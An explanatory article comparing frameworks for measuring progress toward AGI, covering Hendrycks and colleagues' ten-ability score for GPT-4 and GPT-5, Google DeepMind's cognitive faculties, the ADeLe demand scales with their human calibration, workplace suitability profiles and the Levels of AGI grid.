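Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted the broad abilities in CHC theory into a list of ten, which excludes physical skills. Each ability is worth 10% of a total "AGI score", which they used to grade two OpenAI models.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
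|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition-level geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
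| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
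| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability consists of narrower tasks worth a few points at most, and the rules for earning them vary:

- *Science* (2 points). A model gets one point for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take in high school. It gets two points for top grades in two of those subjects. A third adds nothing, because the aim is to test for appreciable knowledge of science and not for knowledge of every subject.
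- *Induction* (4 points). The model solves Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle common in IQ tests, from two unpublished sets. It gets nothing below the human 50th percentile, one point from the 50th to the 90th and two points above that. It can earn these points once for puzzles in pictures and again for puzzles described in words.
- *Avoiding invented facts* (4 points). A model earns all four points if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on a factual quiz, without searching the internet. Otherwise it gets none.
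- *Visual reasoning* (2 points). A model has to score above 80% on each of five tests, one of which is reading clocks.

Thresholds like these can hide a lot of progress. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives results on part of SPACE, one of the five visual tests. GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 had closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but both models scored below 80%, so neither could have earned any credit for visual reasoning.

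The points within an ability aren't obviously in proportion to its parts either. Transcribing speech is worth four points, while planning is worth one. (Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the average with a formula that penalises uneven profiles.)

The definition consists of tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and people can grade a model themselves with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model to the test. But two careful graders could arrive at different totals, so a difference of two or three points shouldn't count for much.

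### What a score of 100% would mean

A typical well-educated adult would score noticeably below 100%, although Benjamin Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?* describes that score as the human level, and most readers will understand it that way.

In the speed tests, a model earns each of the ten points by matching the average well-educated adult. Roughly half of those adults are slower than average on any one test, so they would average about five points out of ten. For the same reason, they would average about three of the six points for fluency, which covers tasks such as listing uses of a pencil. They would also miss the point for generating short videos, which nobody can do without equipment. A typical well-educated adult would therefore lose about nine points on these items, and could lose more on others, such as the questions on multivariable calculus.

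Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a degree. GPT-5 was therefore closer to an ordinary graduate than its 43-point gap to 100% suggests. Nobody can say how much closer, because they give totals for two models but for no actual person.

### What the two profiles show

The profiles are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for the other abilities. Most of its 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from reasoning (7 points), mathematics (6) and hearing (6).

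Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. In one test, a user tells the system that their weight has changed, and a week's worth of experiences later asks it to calculate their body mass index. The system has to use the new weight without a reminder. The tester has to switch off external tools and ask the question in a new session, where the model can't look back through the earlier conversation.

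The other gaps are less separate than they look in the table. GPT-5 lost six points in visual processing, three in working memory and probably two in reasoning because of its difficulties with images. Together these make up about a quarter of all the points it lost, not counting speed tests that involve pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they got the puzzles in words instead of pictures, which moved them from below most people to above most people. Improving the model's vision might therefore raise several of the ten scores together.

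On their project website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now well out of date. A 2026 model would very probably score more than 57%. For example, one point is for adaptation, tested by having a player sort cards by a hidden rule and notice when it changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this skill to ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra surpassed people on most levels. The points for visual reasoning are less certain, because Astra got little more than half of Elorian's everyday visual questions right.

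In October 2025, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note added later to his article with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps, but thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced reasoning models in 2024.

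### Capability contortions

A model that can't form long-term memories may still appear to have them. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and the model will answer as if it had worked on the project for months. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength in one ability to cover for a serious weakness in another. Here, a very large working memory covers for missing long-term storage.

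Their other example is a model that often misremembers facts but can search for them, which hides its unreliable recall. Searching also hides that the model has no memory of its own experiences, such as what happened in last Tuesday's meeting, because a database of documents is not a record of those experiences.

They think these workarounds lead people to expect AGI too early. Long contexts are expensive to run and can overload a model's attention, and in their view the approach fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Models can still reach time horizons of up to 27 hours without remembering anything from the week before, because METR chose tasks that a newcomer could do from written instructions. Missing memory should matter most in work that depends on experience of a project, such as the repairs that METR's own staff finished much faster than contractors.

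The line between a contortion and an ability is less clear. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which could also count as using a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat this as a contortion, and they graded GPT-5 in a mode that can use such steps. People work out long sums on paper too, and few would say that this disguises an inability to do arithmetic. The idea's most useful part is probably its prediction that a contortion will fail when the task grows, because researchers can check that in each case.

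The total can hide a serious weakness, which is also why Hendrycks and colleagues advise against relying on it. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its usefulness. They provide the total for convenience but recommend reporting the profile as well. In practice, people quote the total much more widely than the profile, as happened in Todd's essay, partly because "57%" is easier to fit into a sentence than ten scores.

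### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists a different set of ten abilities, which it calls cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they draw on several of the basic ones.

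The framework scores a system in three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private to prevent contamination, and a third party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

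This method gives the profile a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticises earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, for lacking one. A score of 70 would mean that the system outperforms 70% of the people sampled on that faculty. The faculties need to be weighted only if someone wants a total score.

The paper describes a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system would outperform far fewer people in all ten at once. If it were only just above the median in each faculty, it would fully outperform only people who are below the median in all ten, and nearly everyone else would beat it at something. People below the median in all ten would be 1 in 11 if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about what g would produce if it explained half the variance, and 1 in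 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated.

If a system scored at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, at most 1% of people in the sample could beat it at each one, so at most 10% could beat it at one or more. It would do at least as well as the remaining 90% or more in every faculty, so ranking it against them would not require weighting the faculties.

The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems, and there appears to be no public profile of a real model across all ten faculties. Several of the faculties lack good tests, so when Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to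 one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the aim was to separate reasoning about new problems from recall of training data.

The organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June. Winning tests could fill some of the gaps, but a test of one faculty doesn't provide a full profile, and the competition left out the other five faculties. Its quality control may also have been uneven. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, critics called one grand-prize entry "blatant AI slop". This is a secondhand report from a software blog, and an entry written by AI could still contain a good test.

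### Speed, tools and social ability

The same model could look quite different under the two frameworks. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities and count any time a model spends thinking towards it. Google DeepMind leaves speed out of its ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it for every task. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a company could raise a model's AGI score by buying faster chips without making the model more intelligent. Speed still matters to users, because a self-driving car can fail by recognising a hazard too late.

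The frameworks differ more seriously on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for many of their tests to measure what the model can do unaided. Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, arguing that developers often don't disclose how the parts work and that people use the complete product.

An AI assistant might save notes about each conversation in a file and read them a week later. If Hendrycks and colleagues treated the file as an external tool, the assistant would get no credit for recalling the notes. Google DeepMind's framework is deliberately neutral about how a system remembers, so the same assistant might score higher than most people. A user who wants help with last week's plan will care only that the assistant remembers it. The stricter test is necessary for a researcher who wants to know whether the model can learn a new skill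 from practice, because a model working from notes about a skill often performs worse than one that has learned it.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that testing the whole system has drawbacks. A model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving the people in the baseline the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

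Social ability has no separate score in Hendrycks's profile. Theory of mind is worth two points under reasoning, and GPT-5 earned both. Empathy comes under common sense, and recognising emotions in faces comes under vision. Google DeepMind makes social cognition a faculty and includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and even deception. A model that understood other people's beliefs but was a terrible negotiator could get full marks from Hendrycks and a low percentile from Google DeepMind. For anyone hiring an AI to deal with customers, Google DeepMind's profile would be more useful, provided that somebody can build a good test of negotiation. (A high score in this faculty would not always be good news, because skill at deceiving people counts towards it.)

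### Whether human categories fit machines

The main objection to both lists is that human categories may not fit a machine's abilities. This objection applies especially to CHC theory, which researchers derived from differences in ability between people. The abilities of a machine that learned in another way might group quite differently.

GPT-5's detailed scores give this objection considerable support. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, including speech in noisy surroundings. It got no points for phonetic coding, which includes repeating a nonsense word and deciding whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". Most people who can follow a conversation in a noisy place can do both easily. In speed, GPT-5 earned every point for reading, writing and arithmetic and none for the other seven tasks. A middling score for auditory processing or speed therefore doesn't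 show which tasks it could do and which it couldn't.

Many of GPT-5's scores make more sense if the division is between text and everything else. The matrix results fit this division, since models solved the puzzles much better in words. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an engineer who enlarged the visual puzzles in an ARC-AGI test without changing their logic. A person would hardly notice the change, but it greatly reduced models' scores. The test was supposed to measure reasoning, but these models' scores also depended on the size of the picture, so the test probably lacked measurement invariance.

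The choice of categories also affects the total, even when every category has equal weight. CHC theory separates knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics because people differ in them somewhat independently. Language models learn all three largely from text, so someone could reasonably treat them as one ability. GPT-5 would then have eight abilities instead of ten, with 97% on the combined one and unchanged scores on the others. Its total would fall from 57% to 47%, and GPT-4's would fall from 27% to 19%.

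Like g, categories based on differences between people can miss abilities that nearly everyone has. One such ability is answering easy questions consistently. Kelly and colleagues found that AI models are weak at this, but neither list includes it as a separate ability. Hendrycks and colleagues do ask graders to reword questions, mainly to catch memorised answers, and Google DeepMind treats variation between attempts as a source of uncertainty in the scores.

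Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any definition of it has to start with them. This is a good reason to use human abilities as a checklist. To test whether a machine can do what an educated person can, a tester needs a list of what educated people can do. The list has to include both induction and spatial scanning, whether or not they are separate inside the machine. It matters little that a machine can do things no person can, since nobody claims the list covers everything.

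The reply is much weaker as a defence of the ten scores. A single score for "auditory processing" is informative about a person because someone who does well on half of the tasks will probably do fairly well on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning only 10% of the total, although it strongly predicts other abilities in people, because that correlation may not hold for AI. But the CHC categories come from the same kind of correlation, so the doubt applies to the categories as well as the weights. Their advice to look behind the total is right, and it applies equally to each of the ten scores, since the narrower scores are less convenient but much safer to rely on.

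Google DeepMind's list is somewhat less exposed to the objection because it draws on brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients as well as test scores. Some people with amnesia, for example, can learn a new skill although they can't remember the lessons, which is evidence that learning skills and remembering events are separate in the brain. But this is still evidence about brains, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities outside its categories. The list already includes one ability that people lack, perceiving text directly without seeing or hearing it.

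Researchers could test the categories by giving many models several tasks for each faculty. If "attention" is a real division of machine ability, models that do well on one attention task should tend to do well on the others, even after accounting for newer models being better at almost everything. Attention scores should also predict some aspect of performance at work, such as how often an agent loses track of its instructions in a long project. Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers still need to establish how its faculties relate to real-world performance. Until they do, a low score on either profile is good evidence that a machine lacks something people have, but weak evidence about which jobs it will fail at.

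## Scales built from the demands of tasks

To predict which tasks a machine will fail at, a tester has to measure the tasks as well as the machine. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", measures both on the same scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and Nature published a later version of the paper in April 2026.

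*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the high jump. An athlete who has cleared 85% of her jumps may have faced only low bars. Knowing that she can clear two metres is more useful, because it predicts that she will fail at three. Most AI benchmarks report a success rate, like the 85%, without the difficulty of the tasks.

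### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each of which rates one demand of a question from 0 (none) to 5+. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and its "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to complete it. Both features make a question harder without requiring any particular ability. The list draws partly on CHC theory, but it leaves out working memory and processing speed, which Zhou and colleagues consider uninformative about machines.

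People wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on joint ratings. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the demand.

In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give all 18 ratings for a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

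| Rating | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, social cognition, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

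A benchmark might label this question "medicine" or "calculation", but the ratings show that a model could fail it for several other reasons.

### Reading an ability from a curve

To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, for example, a tester goes through four steps:

1. Run the model on all the questions.
2. At each level of natural science, keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. The medical question drops out, because a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge.
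3. Plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
4. Read off the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. That level is its ability.

METR reads a time horizon off a curve in the same way, but ADeLe repeats the process for each of the 18 demands to produce an ability profile.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural sciences and got 62% of the roughly 3,800 relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions would lower this average to below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike a general factor, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

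Tests of "reasoning" differ in how demanding they are, which helps explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test and below 15% on a demanding one.

The method works less well for the strongest models because few questions are hard enough for them. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models in the study, got 84% of the questions right. Some models' ability scores came out above 5, beyond the range of the ratings. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed every model's success rate falls to zero by an imaginary level 20, and they gave that assumption as much weight as all the real data combined. For models much stronger than o1, the ability score would depend largely on this assumption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the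 shortage of hard questions and propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10.

### How well the ratings predict success

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's ratings and how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with two others that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small Llama model they had fine-tuned for the task.

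They judged the predictors by AUROC and calibration error. The AUROC is the probability that a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. Both are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

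| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (3) | 0.84 (4) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2) | 0.74 (5) | 0.79 (8) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (4) | 0.48 (11) | 0.69 (12) |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama's at separating successes from failures, though their probabilities were more accurate. They were clearly better on new benchmarks, which are the best guide to how the method would do in a new job. Once the questions had ratings, training a predictor for one model took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

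Microsoft reports that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama), which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama. For o1 it fell to 0.71, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama achieved. The o1 result is more worrying for current use, because today's leading models have more in common with o1 than with GPT-4o.

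Much of the predictive power also comes from features that aren't abilities. Using only a question's unusualness, volume and guessability, the predictor still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. But the abilities and knowledge clearly help, because without those three features the predictor reached 0.73 on new benchmarks, close to the 0.75 it reached with all the features. Six selected features did about as well as all 19, so prediction on these benchmarks may need far fewer than 18 scales, although the most useful scales differed between families of models.

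These predictors learn directly from the model's record on the rated questions, not from its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability in the profile, turns the 18 differences into probabilities and averages them. Its AUROC was 0.76 at best, even on the questions that had produced the profile. The profile is a readable summary of what a model can do, but the full record gives more accurate forecasts.

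### Tying the levels to people

A model's score of 4.3 is measured against questions, not people. To tell whether 4.3 is above human level, we need to know how many people can answer questions at that level.

Zhou and colleagues aimed to design the levels so that a random group of 10 people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level-1 question. The group size rises to 100 for level 2, 1,000 for level 3, and so on. At level 3, about 3 in every 1,000 people should be able to answer, since 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.95. People who can answer questions at a given level should therefore be about ten times as rare as those who can answer questions at the level below.

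Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to find out whether the levels work like this. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L),

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly and B is the factor by which success falls at each level. If the original design is right, B is 10 for every ability.

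Human baselines in AI research are often small and unrepresentative, so Romero and colleagues turned to five existing sets of human results, keeping only questions that need no pictures:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14
- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning puzzles, whose main sample had an average age of 26 and was about 75% American
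- UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test, which 168,415 British adults took
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States answered

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to adjust for the difference. One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19% of the students got it right. The researchers gave the models this information and a description of the students, then asked what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

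Nobody can check that answer, because nobody has given the test to a sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues tested the language models on an easier version of the task. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

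These errors are best judged against a cruder method, which assumes that everyone does exactly as well as the group and has an average error of about 0.07 on ICAR and 0.13 on TIMSS. The language models cut the error on ICAR roughly in half. On TIMSS, two of them did slightly better than the crude method and three did worse. All five were also worse at telling which TIMSS questions were harder, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the crude method.

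The TIMSS results were particularly poor outside the English-speaking world. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.59 in a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method's errors aren't random, because they grow predictably with cultural distance. Even if they are right, this is a problem for a method meant to estimate how the whole world would do, since most people live in countries that are culturally distant from England and the United States.

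The language models also disagreed about the success rate of the world's population as a whole. Across 57 estimates based on TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1 put this rate an average of 9 percentage points away from the test-takers' own rate. The other four models put it 43 to 45 points away, so their estimates differed from DeepSeek's by at least 34 points on average. There is no way to tell which model was closer to the true rate.

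### Why "level 3" differs between abilities

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to work out B for each kind of demand. For every question, they converted the estimated success rate into an observed level, using the original assumption that each level is ten times as rare as the last. They then drew a straight line through the average observed level at each rated level. If the line has slope m and starts at a, then

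p = √10 × 10^(−(a + mL)), and B = 10^m.

For comprehension, m is 0.20 and a is 1.02. At level 3, the exponent is −(1.02 + 0.60) = −1.62, so p is about 7.6%, or 1 person in 13. The same calculation gives very different results for other demands:

| Demand | Base B | Fall in success from level 1 to level 3 | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000-fold | 1 in 2,800 |
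| Attention | 17 | 300-fold | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 26-fold | 1 in 270 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold | 1 in 13 |

On these estimates, 200 times as many people can answer a level-3 comprehension question as can answer a level-3 volume question. Romero and colleagues describe the base for comprehension as roughly 1, which would mean that higher-level comprehension questions are barely harder for people than lower-level ones.

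Unequal bases can reverse the conclusions someone draws from a profile. A model with 5 in comprehension and 3 in knowledge looks stronger in comprehension. But about 1 person in 33 can answer a level-5 comprehension question, and only 1 in 270 can answer a level-3 knowledge question, so the model's knowledge would be more unusual in a person. Llama-3.1-405B's 4.3 in natural sciences would be rarer still, because it means the model has a 50% chance of answering questions that about 1 person in 2,250 could answer. Romero and colleagues likewise find that, once the scales are comparable, current AI stands out more for its knowledge than for its other abilities.

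These bases are rough, though, because they come from language models' guesses about the world, and each line is fitted to at most five points. The fit is almost perfect for forming new concepts (R² = 0.98) but much weaker for comprehension (0.43) and unusualness (0.12).

The slope for social cognition was negative, which makes no sense as it stands because it would mean that people find questions easier when they require more social understanding. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4, and they leave social cognition out of their table of bases.

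The rubric may also be partly at fault. To illustrate the scale, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a classic false-belief test may be at level 4. Under the original design, only about 1 person in 3,000 should pass a level-4 test, but most six-year-olds pass this one. Until someone fixes the scale, a model's social cognition score can't support any claim about how the model compares with people.

The scale's reference population is the whole world, including babies and people with dementia, so an AI system could beat the average person on this scale and still do worse than most educated adults. Romero and colleagues argue that their unit, like the metre, is defined by convention and can be used to measure anyone, including a group of graduates. The choice of reference population therefore matters less, provided that the unit has the same length for every ability, which the bases are supposed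 to ensure.

### Matching profiles to work

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied the same approach to jobs. They wrote rubrics for 18 abilities that most adults share, such as planning, language and recalling facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated how much each of 19,535 benchmark questions demanded these abilities. Their ratings did not agree well enough on two abilities, so the team dropped those. The team merged the remaining 16 into eight, because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others too. It then estimated profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

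To find out what jobs require, the team surveyed 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18. For each chosen activity, the employee then designed a "robot helper" by picking the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of its abilities:

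S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × …

Each θ is the system's level in one ability, and each w is the share of points that employees gave to that ability. This rule has moderate compensability, meaning that strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in another. The six systems averaged about 268 for recalling facts and about 1.3 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). For an activity that needed both equally, the ordinary average would be 135, the geometric mean 19, and the result of counting only the weakest ability 1.3.

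Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at integrating information, though the gap was within the margin of error. The choice of rule made very little difference to which system came first. When Prunty and colleagues varied the compensability from very low to very high, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its lead only in administration, and only at the highest setting.

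The ranking was so stable partly because, whatever the activity, employees gave most of their points to planning, language, and memory for facts, procedures and the task at hand. With such similar weights, the 18 activities were close to being one test, and a single ranking would have served almost as well as 18 for choosing among these six systems.

The similarity of the weights may be misleading. Employees rarely chose object permanence or spatial reasoning, and Prunty and colleagues suspect that people don't notice themselves using such abilities. A warehouse worker, for example, is unlikely to list knowing that a box still exists when it is hidden behind another as a job skill. Object permanence was also the systems' weakest ability, so the scores probably overstate how suited the systems are to physical work.

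The points also measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the job demands. Language may be the most important ability for both a receptionist and a treaty negotiator, but the negotiator needs far more of it. A high score therefore identifies a promising system to try but doesn't give its chance of success. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving workers some of the same test questions so that people and machines would have comparable profiles. They have not yet done this, so their scores can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would do any of these activities better than the person who does it now.

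## Levels-of-AGI frameworks

Most people who ask how close AI is to human level want a simpler answer than eighteen ability scores. Several groups have instead proposed scales, usually with about five levels. The best known is "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position*. After reviewing nine definitions of AGI, they decided that a useful definition should measure what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should consider both how many tasks the system can do and how well, leave out physical tasks, and define stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

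### Performance and generality

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems on a grid. The rows show performance, meaning how well a system does tasks compared with people, and the columns show generality. A narrow system does one task or a limited set, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
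|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Paying people online to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
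| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. This sets a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, because the system has to beat the best person but not by a wide margin.

The grid doesn't rank every pair of systems. AlphaGo is three levels above the 2023 version of ChatGPT, but it can only play Go, so calling it more capable makes little sense. Within the general column, though, every system gets one level, so that column is a single scale.

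A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging overall and recommended that developers also publish this mix of levels.

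### The separate ladder of autonomy

A second scale describes how much people leave to the AI and lists, for each level, the kind of system that would probably make that arrangement work.

| Autonomy level | Arrangement | Example | What it probably takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | Nothing |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
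| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and a person gives guidance | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

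The same model can be a consultant in one office and a collaborator in another, so this ladder doesn't rank systems by ability. People may also have good reasons to stay on a low rung, as when someone learning to drive has to drive the car themselves, however good self-driving becomes.

Companies have given AI systems considerable autonomy without waiting for a Virtuoso AGI, as OpenAI has with its research agents. But the word "agent" does not reliably indicate a system's autonomy level. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that people use it both for a system that only calls a tool and for one that independently pursues an objective through many steps. OpenAI's "intern" works under human direction, so it is not at level 5 even if it is called an agent.

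### One system on four levels

The general column only works as a scale if people agree on which tasks to include, how many count as "most", and who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues left the first two questions open.

Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on half of the tasks and at the 30th on the rest. It is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means at least half, but only Emerging if "most" means more than half, because all its other results are below the 50th percentile. Under the second definition, adding one task at the 99th percentile to a list of 100 would move the system from Emerging (level 1) to Virtuoso (level 4), skipping Competent and Expert.

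Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%. They mention 90% as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. Under a 90% rule, the system would have to reach the 50th percentile on 40 of its 50 weak tasks just to become Competent.

A system's level also depends on whom it is compared with. The framework compares it with adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing in English it would use people who are literate and fluent in English. To see how much this matters, suppose that 40% of adults have the skill for any given task, that the system beats everyone who lacks it, and that the best tenth of the skilled adults do the task professionally.

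On its weak tasks, the system beats 60% + (30% × 40%) = 72% of all adults but none of the professionals. On its strong tasks, only 1% of skilled adults beat it. They are all professionals and make up a tenth of all professionals, so the system is at the 90th percentile of that group.

| Compared with | Strong half | Weak half | Level if "most" is at least 50% | Level if "most" is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
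| All adults | above 99th | 72nd | Virtuoso | Competent |
| Adults with the skill | 99th | 30th | Virtuoso | Emerging |
| Professionals | 90th | below all | Expert | Emerging |

One system, with the same abilities throughout, can therefore be at any level from 1 to 4.

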